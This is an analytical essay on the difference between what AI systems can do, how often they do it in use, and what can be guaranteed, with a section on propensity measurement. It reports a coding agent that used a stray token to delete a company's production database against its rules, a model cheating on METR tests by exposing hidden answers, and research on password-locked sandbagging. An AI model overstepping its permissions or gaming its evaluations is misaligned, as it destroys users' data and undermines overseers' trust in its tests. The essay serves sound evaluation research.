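# What AI systems can do, what they do in use, and what can be guaranteed about them

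## Three claims about AI behaviour: it can, it does, it always will

People make three kinds of claim about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves: that it can do something, that it does so with some frequency in ordinary use, and that under stated conditions it always will or never will. Evidence that settles one of these claims usually does not settle the others, but people often confuse them, both in conversation and in print. They may treat a recorded demonstration as a forecast of what users will encounter, or a round of tests without failures as assurance that the system will never fail.

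The problem is older than AI. Philosophers distinguish a glass's fragility from its breaking, and computer scientists were arguing in the 1960s about what testing a program establishes. AI agents have made the problem matter more in practice, because their mistakes are actions and not just bad answers. An agent is a language model (a network trained on text to produce text) that operates software by reading files, running commands and calling online services, often with nobody checking each step.

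### A deleted database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held the live data those firms relied on every day. Live Science reported the incident in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and the fullest account is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then found an access token (a string of characters that an online service accepts as proof of authority) in an unrelated file and used it to send one delete command to Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data.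 The command deleted the volume, the storage unit that held the database, along with the backups stored on it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume goes against the purpose of that rule, even though the rule covers only git commands.

Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's programming interface (API) accepted it as it would have accepted any other script's. But the two sides disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, complains that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make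 the right choice obvious and the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Other agents have done much the same. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Replit agent had deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any change, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives. A year later, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described how a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of that data.

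### The claims in symbols

Suppose a company is about to give a coding agent access to its servers, and someone asks whether the agent might delete the production database. Let B stand for the behaviour "the agent deletes the production database although nobody asked it to". B describes what happens to the data, so the PocketOS case counts whatever the agent was trying to do. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence of what caused an action, but if this one is right, the agent was not trying to delete production data.

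Let c be a context, which might include the task, the files within reach, the error messages and a stray token on the disk. P(B|c) is the probability of B given that context. It is a probability because a language model normally draws its words at random from a weighted list, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The notation is a shorter form of the one in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), which uses p(v | π, θ) for the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the context and properties θ of the system. The shorter form omits θ because it stays fixed here.

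Capability is then the claim that a context exists in which the behaviour is likely enough to matter:

there is some c with P(B|c) ≥ τ

Without the threshold τ (tau), the claim would be trivially true. Almost every word on the model's weighted list has some weight, so almost any output has a probability above zero, including a perfect delete command produced by accident.

Observed behaviour concerns an average. Let D(c) be the share of real use that consists of context c; D as a whole is the deployment distribution, the mix of situations a system meets, with their frequencies. The rate in use is

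R = the sum, over all contexts c, of D(c) × P(B|c)

Nobody can compute R directly, so people estimate it as k/n, where n is the number of recorded sessions in a sample and k is the number in which a person or tool detected the behaviour.

A guarantee covers each case in a stated set S of contexts:

for every c in S, P(B|c) ≤ ε

In the strictest case, ε (epsilon) is zero and B never happens inside S. The inequality might be true without anyone having grounds to assert it. It becomes a guarantee when somebody can justify it, and the justification always rests on assumptions about the inputs, the equipment and the surroundings.

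An invented example shows how much the three claims can differ. Suppose that one session in 10,000 combines a credentials error with a powerful token in a nearby file, and that the agent deletes the database in half of those sessions and in no others. The agent is then capable of B at any threshold up to 0.5. Its rate in use is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or about 50 deletions per million sessions. A company that ran a trial of 1,000 sessions would have roughly a 95% chance of seeing none. A guarantee with ε = 0 would hold for all sessions without a powerful token nearby, but would fail for the full set.

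Capability and guarantee claims both concern the worst context, whereas the rate concerns the average one. A guarantee that covered every possible context, with ε below τ, would contradict the capability claim, because it would mean that there is no context in which B happens with probability τ or more. Proving that a system cannot do B is therefore as hard as proving that it never will. In practice, S does not include every possible context, so a system can be fully capable of B outside S while a sound guarantee holds within it.

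Voudouris and colleagues would object that a threshold loses most of what we want to know. They treat a capability as the whole curve relating the probability of success to the difficulty of the task, much as one measures a material's fragility by finding the force that breaks it. They also separate capability from propensity, which is how readily a system does what it can do, and which varies with incentives and cues in the context. The objection seems right about measurement, but a yes-or-no version is enough for the logic of "can", "does" and "always", and it has the advantage that we can see exactly what would refute it.

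### Which inferences hold

| What someone knows | What they infer | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a production database once | It can do so | Yes; how readily it would do so again in that context takes repeated runs |
| The agent can delete the database | It does so often, or at some particular rate | No; the contexts concerned may be rare in use, or absent |
| No deletion has occurred so far | The agent cannot do it | No; use may not yet have included the context that brings it out |
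| No deletion has occurred so far | It never will | No; the record covers only the sessions in it |
| A guarantee with ε = 0 holds over S | No deletion will occur inside S | Yes, as long as the assumptions hold |
| A guarantee holds over S | No deletion will occur anywhere | No |
| A guarantee holds over S | Deletions will be rare in use | Only if nearly all use falls inside S |
| The agent deleted a database inside S | The claim "never inside S" was false | Yes, unless one of its assumptions had failed |
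| The agent completed a difficult job once | It is reliable at that job | No |

Strictly, one deletion proves only that P(B|c) was above zero in that context. But the PocketOS deletion was clearly not the result of a chance string of words, since the agent located a token, picked the right command and composed a valid request. Estimating P(B|c), for example to check it against a threshold of 0.5, would require recreating the context and running it many times. The case also does not show how often such deletions happen. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists it as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Such lists are useful for the count k, but they do not provide n. Nobody has published the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted a production database but did not, so the known cases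 are compatible with a rate of one in a thousand and with one in a hundred million.

The reverse error is to treat a clean record as proof of inability. A wine glass that has stood in a cupboard for thirty years without being knocked is still fragile. Even a low average rate, accurately measured, is weak evidence about contexts that rarely come up in use. If the average rate is R and context c makes up a share D(c) of use, then P(B|c) can be at most R / D(c). With the invented figures above, the limit for the stray-token sessions is 0.00005 / 0.0001 = 0.5, so the behaviour could still occur in up to half of them. For a context that has never come up, the average sets no limit.

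A guarantee over S also limits the average rate in use, but less tightly. If a share δ (delta) of real use falls outside S, that rate can be as high as ε + δ. A guarantee of no deletions that covers 99% of sessions still allows a deletion in one session out of a hundred.

Passing tests does not guarantee that a system is correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

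In a less-quoted part of his argument, he notes that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of those 2^54 multiplications in its working life. He still insists that it get all of them right, because nobody knows in advance which few it will have to do. The same reasoning supports wanting a guarantee over S even when harm depends on the rate in use, because nobody knows the deployment distribution beforehand, and a claim that holds for every context in S does not depend on how often each one comes up.

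Dijkstra's remark applies to a mechanism treated as a black box. He held that correctness can't be demonstrated under that condition, and his remedy was to look inside. In *Structured programming*, an August 1969 working paper that contains the same sentence, he concludes that a proof of correctness should depend only on the text of the program. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that "never" is too strong when the inputs are few, because trying every input in a finite set proves the absence of bugs within that set. This exception helps less with a language model. A program of the kind Dijkstra discussed gives the same answer each time, so one run per input is enough, but an agent that leaves a database alone in one run may delete it in another with an identical context.

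AI companies and governments rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Dijkstra's point applies here too. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop with academics, officials and companies that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, yet people often take its results as an assurance. In a small example from the PocketOS case, Crane told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, about the deletion, and Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals [tests] for this."

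### Who has to prove what

A harmful behaviour is easier to prove possible than to rule out. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can destroy a database, but the claim that it will not must hold in every context in S, including those nobody has thought of.

When people want a behaviour, the burden of proving the general claim shifts to the vendor. Suppose a vendor shows an agent moving a large database to a new format with every record intact. This proves that the agent can do it, but a buyer needs assurance that the agent will succeed with probability at least 1 − ε in every context in S. A doubter can refute "always" with one failure, and "99% of the time" with a fair count of how often the agent fails. One recorded failure can therefore be nearly decisive against a claim that a system is safe, while one recorded success is almost no evidence that it is reliable. The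 same standard applies to both claims, because leaving the production database alone is itself a wanted behaviour, and a thousand sessions in which an agent does so do not prove that it is reliable.

Long tasks make the gap wider. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's multi-step task if every step must succeed and failures are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts, so a vendor can easily record a success by trying several times.

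### Model or system

Each claim needs a more precise subject than "the AI". The subject can be the model, which is the trained network, or the system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and filters. At PocketOS, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the system also included Cursor, the project's rules, the token on the disk and an interface that carried out deletions without asking for confirmation.

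What counts as context depends on whether a claim is about a model or a system. In a claim about a model, tools and permissions are part of c, and Voudouris and colleagues list the availability of tools among the features of context that may matter. "There is some c" then covers every set-up that anyone might build around the model. In a claim about a system, the set-up is fixed, and c covers only what varies within it. A model can therefore be capable of B while a system that contains it is not, for instance because the system's only credentials open the staging copy. A system can also do things that its model cannot do alone, since a model on its own produces text and cannot delete anything. CSET similarly objects that most red-teaming examines a model in isolation and so misses failures that arise from its interaction with other services.

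Railway's next step changed the system but not the model. Railway's web dashboard had long held deleted volumes for 48 hours, during which the owner could undo the deletion. The API, which the agent used, had no such delay. The protection therefore held for a set S of deletions made through the dashboard, and the agent's deletion fell outside it. Railway then extended the delay to the API. According to the company's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), an "overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data in a single call. The claim "this system can destroy a volume for good with one API call" went from true to false, although Claude Opus 4.6 and its tendency to send delete commands did not change that week.

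Crane had asked for changes of this kind. He wrote that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to be in the token system and the API. Abdelwahab went further and wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward". This guarantee about the system is plausible if it means only that a deletion made through Railway's own interfaces can't cause the immediate and final loss of a volume, assuming, among other things, that somebody notices within 48 hours. It would be false if it meant that an agent cannot destroy a customer's data, because an agent with the database's password could overwrite every record without deleting the volume.

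Users may not even know which model they are using. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* that Anthropic's software around the model had automatically switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, before the command that deleted the files, and that the switch may have contributed. If the developer had tested the model he selected, his results would have been about a different model from the one that deleted his files.

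## Capability: what successes and failures in tests prove

If a model has a capability whenever some context exists in which a behaviour is likely enough, then some trivial tricks count as skills. Suppose a tester tells a model "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer every time, but the tester hasn't learned whether it can add. The example comes from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think that people who build and test models mostly use a definition like this, which requires only reliable success under some set of conditions, and that it needs one more condition.

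### Succeeding by trying

Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities using conditionals like this since the early twentieth century. In Harding and Sharadin's exact version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (the prompt, the way of sampling words, the tools), its output reliably succeeds at X across a range of suitable tasks whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at doing X.

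"Tried" here implies nothing about an inner life, and the two philosophers offer a behavioural test for whether a model tried. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. A model that is really adding gives a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". The model instructed to print 57 fails as soon as the numbers change. The two philosophers admit that the test is coarse. In translation, for example, nearly any change to the input changes the right answer, so the tester has nothing irrelevant left to vary. Sometimes only examining the inside of the model could settle what it was doing.

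Under the analysis, a lucky success does not show that a system has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each word at random. On some run it will write a flawless database migration. That run would not count as an attempt, because UNIFORM's output does not depend on the task, and the success would not happen again anyway.

Memorised answers are harder to interpret. Kevin, their invented antiques expert, sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error, but only because he has seen every one of them before with its label. He could not reliably judge an unfamiliar vase. They accept that an auctioneer who handled only those vases could still usefully employ him. This seems right, and it means that a memorised success doesn't show that a system can do new tasks, but may still show that it can do a particular job. For example, a coding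 agent that recites a published fix can still fix a company's bug if it is the same bug.

When a model needed human help to succeed, it is unclear whose capability the success shows. Harding and Sharadin separate "the model can do X" from "a person can do X using the model". For example, an inexperienced programmer might produce working malware with a model that could not write it alone. They leave the relation between the two claims to another paper. One workable rule is to include the help in the claim if it carried information about the solution. A message telling the agent to continue carries none, so it can be treated as a background condition. If an engineer had to point out which table was corrupt during a database migration, the claim should be "the agent can finish the migration once somebody has found the corrupt table".

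The analysis is not useful for accidents like the PocketOS deletion. If the agent was aiming at the staging copy, the run counts only as a botched clean-up when judged as evidence of skill, but it still deleted the production data. The trying condition therefore belongs in claims about skill, and the bare formula, which covers only what happens, is better for accidents. Harding and Sharadin note a looser sense of "can", in which a model can do anything it has done, and grant that this sense may matter when people decide where to deploy a model.

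Conditional analyses of ability also have trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose that training made a model refuse to write hate speech under every possible prompt. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say that the model had lost the ability. Philosophers raised the same objection about human ability in the 1960s. The proposed repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and to measure availability by the probability that the model takes that action. This requires the threshold τ again, because someone has to decide how improbable an action can be before it counts as unavailable.

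### From one success to "it can"

Most claims that a model can do something start from one recorded success. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system under test produced the result, and nobody else supplied the hard part.
2. The result met the real requirement as well as the scorer's version of it.
3. The system got there by doing the task, without recalling the answer or cheating.
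4. It would succeed again often enough to pass the threshold.
5. The test task is the task named in the conclusion, or close enough to it.

Scorers can fail good work and pass bad work. Harding and Sharadin mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, when the model had only changed how it formatted its code and the scorer could not handle the new format. Conversely, a scorer that checks only whether a migrated database opens would pass a migration that lost half the records.

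Contamination means that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. Researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score on them was weak evidence of causal reasoning. People outside the developer usually can't inspect the training data, so testers now compare a model's results on published tasks with its results on tasks that have stayed private. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran this comparison on its own test suite. Most models did about as well either way, but the headline figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, fell by 40% when METR left out the public tasks.

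The drop may well not be due to contamination, though it looks that way. A handful of public tasks about optimising AI research code accounted for almost all of it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model also does unusually well on other optimisation work. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. The comparison can therefore raise a doubt about a success, but it can't settle that doubt.

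Cheating has become a larger problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. These runs prove that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment, but they don't show whether it could have done the tasks honestly.

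Even a genuine success may support a narrower claim than the one people draw from it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in cyber skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separated that claim into finding weaknesses in software and developing ways to exploit them. Finding many flaws doesn't show that a model can exploit any of them.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability. This is true if all five premises hold, and they caution that success in one setting may not carry over to another. In practice, establishing the premises takes more work than the demonstration.

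### How often counts as "can"

With the other premises in place, the claim still depends on the threshold. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has an independent 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A developer can truthfully report the 87% success rate with 100 attempts, but a user who runs the model once has only a 2% chance of success. Which figure matters depends on how much harm a failed attempt does and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. If a computer can check each answer, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language, and attempts take little compute, 100 attempts are nearly as useful as a model that reliably succeeds on the first.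 For a company migrating its only copy of a database, the 2% figure matters more because a failed attempt could destroy the data.

The two figures measure different things, but people still compare them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that studies of red-teaming often compare success rates computed in different ways, for example one from a single attempt and another from the best of many. A larger sample does not fix this mistake, which they liken to comparing the two-year survival rate under a new drug with the three-year survival rate under the old one.

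*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds instead of one. Under a fixed computing budget, a problem counts as out of reach if the model's probability of solving it is practically zero, and as within the model's capability only if that probability passes a higher threshold. Problems that the model solves occasionally fall in between. This keeps lucky guesses from counting as capabilities, but evaluators still have to choose the higher threshold and state the budget. For example, if a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of success is 2% when the budget allows one attempt, but about 87% when it allows a hundred independent attempts.

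Tests of long tasks show how far the threshold can move a claim. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a length, which is the time that a skilled person needs for it, either measured or estimated. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). Neither horizon is the length of time a model can work unattended, a misreading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects.

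In METR's figures of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes. Both figures come from the same runs and curve, so it is fair to report that the model can do twelve-hour tasks or one-hour tasks, depending on the success rate required. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds.

The 20-second figure is not a measurement. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The curve is also sensitive to results on easy tasks. When METR replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, as expected. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the corrected data allowed a steeper curve.

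The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average, and success rates on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on the older model GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pass@k formula works for a single task with its own success rate p, but it misleads when p is an average over easy and impossible tasks. With an average of 50% and six attempts, the formula gives 98%, but an agent that never solves a third of the tasks can't get above 67% however often it tries.

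A small number of attempts leaves the threshold in doubt even for one task. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 3 complete runs in 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a computer network, and later 6 in 10. The earlier result already shows that AI can complete the attack, since a long chain of correct steps does not happen by chance. The success rate is much less certain. An exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. These intervals overlap so much that the twenty attempts alone could not show that performance had improved.

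### From failure to "it cannot"

A failed test covers only the contexts tested, and the failure may come from the prompt, the tools, the time limit or a broken task. The model may also have refused, which Harding and Sharadin would not count as an attempt. They suggest discarding refusals and measuring how often the model succeeds on the remaining outputs. In their view, training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries and barely changes what it could do.

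GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test of this advice, because METR worked out its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures is a cautious way to estimate how much honest work the model will deliver. It is the least cautious choice in the table for estimating the most the model could do, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. The figure of 11.3 hours is a lower bound in this respect, though an uncertain one, as the interval shows. Discarding the runs follows Harding and Sharadin's rule, but they warned that the rule gives weak evidence when few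 attempts remain. Here, discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

METR calls none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's skills in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this upper limit on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend.

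Running the same model in a different way can greatly raise its score. Barnett and Thiergart emphasize the best-known case, from 2024. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The model's weights had not changed, so the original 5% was far below what it could already do.

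Developers can also hide a model's abilities on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. They could often recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. A tester who had only prompted the models without the password would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the ability.

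Later results show that further elicitation does not always raise scores as much. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million raised the score only modestly. The choice of scaffold made more difference. METR's scaffold gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, while OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, gave an estimate of under an hour on a roughly comparable set of tasks. A tester who used only Codex, assuming that the developer's own scaffold would get the best results from its model, would have reported less than half the horizon that METR measured with its own scaffold.

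The choice of tasks can also shift the figure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. With the new suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR attributes most such changes to the tasks themselves and to random variation between runs.

### Whether tests can support an upper limit

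Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like these that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. They regard this as a limit of any testing based on observed behaviour, however thorough. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. A model that fails a test may pass it a month later with new tools or further training. It may also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task could still complete the whole task in use.

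They make an exception for misuse by people. There the tester needs to know only what an attacker could get out of the model, and can get more out of it by using means the attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training or the ability to fine-tune. The exception fails if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, because attackers then have the same means. It also doesn't cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found or deliberately do badly in tests. Fine-tuning only partly solves the problem of deliberate poor performance, because it needs examples of good performance, and none exist for skills beyond those of any human.

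As a point about proof, the argument is correct, and it follows directly from "there is some context". But Barnett and Thiergart also say that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent, and how strong it is depends on how good the search was. Let π be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and let s be the probability that the tests would bring it out if it were there. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model has it anyway is

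π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If π = 0.5, a search that finds nothing leaves a probability of 33% when s = 0.5, 9% when s = 0.9, and 1% when s = 0.99. The probability reaches zero only if s is exactly 1, so Barnett and Thiergart's point about bounds still holds. But a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence, and the dispute is about whether anybody can know s.

Stronger elicitation raises s without revealing its value. To estimate s, testers can use a positive control, as a chemist does by checking that a test for lead gives a reading on a sample known to contain lead. Password-locked models can serve as such samples. If a team hides twenty abilities and its methods recover eighteen, it has some reason to put s near 0.9 for abilities of that kind. That estimate may be too high for other abilities, because one that researchers have locked behind a password may be easier to bring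 out than one that a model strategically conceals or one that needs a tool nobody has invented.

A test also needs a control to show that it would have registered a higher ability. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR constructed a hypothetical composite agent from the best result any agent achieved on each task. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or more than 15 after METR removed seven tasks that appeared broken. METR treats this figure as biased upwards because selecting the best results afterwards favours lucky runs. It still shows that the test could measure a horizon longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes.

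A third reply is to accept that some ability may remain hidden and allow for it with a safety margin. METR wanted to know whether models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or keep themselves running independently of people while evading shutdown. It judged that time horizons of up to 20 hours, about seven times what it had measured, would still be too short for either. It then looked for errors large enough to use up that margin. Dropping the broken tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also read the model's reasoning and found no deliberate underperformance, but called this evidence weak. For what it could not see, it relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, including that the company had not suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared every technique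 known to improve performance drastically.

This argument is reasonable, but it could fail if either of two assumptions is wrong. The first is that better elicitation would not multiply the horizon by seven, which the checks support for the scaffolds and budgets that METR tried. The second is that the suite's tasks are, if anything, easier than the dangerous work. METR bases this on its experience that agents that solve hour-long programming problems have failed badly at stocking a vending machine or organising a small party.

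The margin also shrinks with time. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. By March, METR had already reported 11 hours 59 minutes for a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.6, measured on the enlarged suite. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A suite with that limit cannot show that a model falls short of 20 hours, so reaching the same conclusion about new models would require harder tasks or a different argument.

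## Propensity: how readily a system does what it can do

A model that can delete a production database might do so at the first obstacle, or only under extreme pressure. Capability tests are not designed to show which, because testers choose the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best performance. Finding out requires a measure of propensity. This matters particularly for coding agents, because the skills that let an agent migrate a database also let it delete one, and nobody can remove the ability to delete without damaging the ability to migrate.

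### Dispositions

Philosophers call a property like the fragility of a wine glass a disposition. Unlike the redness of an apple, which anyone can see, fragility concerns what would happen in conditions that may never arise. Voudouris and colleagues take three requirements from the philosophical literature. Properties of the glass and the blow must together cause the breaking; fragility must come in degrees; and it must make sense to compare the fragility of two glasses that have never received the same blow.

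The causal requirement rules out treating a pattern in past behaviour as a disposition, but it doesn't require knowing the mechanism. A tester can keep a model the same and vary its context without understanding what happens inside the network.

Voudouris and colleagues write both capability and propensity in terms of the probability p(v | π, θ), where π stands for the features of the context. Capability is how this probability changes with demands, the features that make the behaviour harder to carry out, such as the number of digits in a sum. Propensity is how it changes with incentives, the features that make a system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour, such as whether the prompt presents an action as justified or whether anybody seems to be watching.

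In the PocketOS case, composing a valid delete request was a demand, and the credential error that blocked the agent's task was an incentive to look for a way round it. The stray token is harder to classify because it both made the deletion easier and offered a way past the error. Voudouris and colleagues treat capability and propensity as conceptually independent, but a tester who varied only whether the token was present could not tell which of the two the results measured.

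### One rate, two curves

Suppose that models A and B each delete a database without permission in 5% of runs of the same staged scenario. The scenario puts pressure on the agent, such as a deadline, and testers can raise or lower that pressure. The original scenario is at level 2 on their scale. The odds of a deletion are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Each extra level of pressure multiplies those odds by 1.2 for model A and by 4 for model B.

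| Pressure | Model A deletes in | Model B deletes in |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 3.5% of runs | 0.3% of runs |
| Level 2 (the staged scenario) | 5% | 5% |
| Level 4 | 7% | 46% |
| Level 6 | 10% | 93% |

Running each model 50 times at level 4 would almost certainly reveal the difference between them, with about 23 deletions by B and three or four by A. The testers would never find it by repeating the original scenario, no matter how many runs they did.

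Neither model is safer in general. If all real sessions were at level 0, A would delete more than ten times as many databases as B. If sessions were split between levels 0 and 6, B would do more damage overall once more than about 3.7% of them were at level 6. A company therefore needs both the curve and the deployment distribution to choose between the models.

The invented example assumes a scale of pressure, but defining that scale is the hard part of real measurement. Voudouris and colleagues insist that testers define it before they see any results. If a tester calls a scenario "high pressure" because models misbehave in it, the finding that models misbehave under high pressure is true by definition. They concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features of a context drive a behaviour like deception. In their view, red-teaming does not measure propensity, because it samples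 only a small region of contexts where testers expected trouble and reveals little about the rest of the curve.

### Too little and too much

Tests of propensity easily end up measuring capability too. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an essay from early 2024, points out that a model will make fewer false statements as it learns more facts, even if it is no more inclined to be honest. A rising score on a truthfulness test may therefore show only that the model knows more.

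In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate propensity from capability by using easy questions, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect a tendency. They studied four fairly harmless traits: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge.

Their mathematical model starts from a difference between abilities and tendencies. More skill at arithmetic never makes a sum harder, but an agent can be too cautious as well as too reckless. They therefore give each task a band of suitable values for the trait, from b₁ to b₂. If θ is the system's own value, then

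P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steeply the probability of success falls at the edges of the band, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. At either edge, the probability of success is about one half. In the paper's example, a model that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference leads to the wrong choice, so the band is wider.

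For each trait they assembled about 250 multiple-choice questions, and a language model used a written rubric to estimate the band for each question. They then tested twelve models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and ten from six families such as Llama and Qwen. Each model answered under seven sets of instructions, ranging from strongly biased one way to strongly biased the other, and once without these instructions. The measured trait usually followed the instructions, with a correlation of 0.9 or more in most cases. Without these instructions, the models differed widely. On a scale of risk aversion where the instructions ran from −3 to +3, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is extremely risk-seeking, and a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10.

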